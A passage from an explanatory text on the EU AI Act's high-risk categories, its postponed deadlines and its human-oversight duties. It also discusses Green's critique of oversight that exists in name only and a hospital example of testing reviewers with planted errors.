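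The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk by its use. Annex III covers uses such as choosing job applicants, deciding who qualifies for public benefits and triaging emergency patients. An agent that furnishes a dental practice would not normally count as high-risk.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and toys, they start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

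Article 14 mostly doesn't specify where to place the checks. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, so it is compatible with Anthropic's advice. The main exception is AI that uses faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. At least two competent people must normally confirm such a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is the arrangement in the last row of the ten-stage table, and it is less effective if both people tend to miss the same errors.

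### Oversight in name only

Requiring human oversight by law does not ensure that it works. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Green also found that, because the policies seem to offer protection, they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, and for agencies and suppliers to avoid responsibility when an algorithm does harm.

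If an official has to confirm an algorithm's decisions on 200 benefit claims in an eight-hour day, each claim gets less than two and a half minutes, and the official will probably confirm nearly everything. When a family wrongly loses its benefits, the agency can say that a person made the decision, although that person had no real chance to notice the mistake. Green made a similar point in 2025, saying that overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review (quoted by Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

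Green wants institutions to take over much of the responsibility. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One reply is that Green's evidence counts against badly designed oversight more than against oversight itself. A reviewer who knows the subject can catch many of an AI's errors, as people did in the bird identification task described in the previous section. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, so a person's presence is not enough, and Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

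This reply is only partly convincing. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and training people about automation bias doesn't guarantee that they will overcome it. But the reply and Green's proposal both make oversight depend on evidence that it works, so they lead to much the same test. The hospital could run that test by planting errors in a draft of the dosing table. If its pharmacists find few of them in the time they will actually have, a second signature from someone equally rushed won't help much. The hospital should give them more time, divide the table into smaller parts, or keep the job for people.
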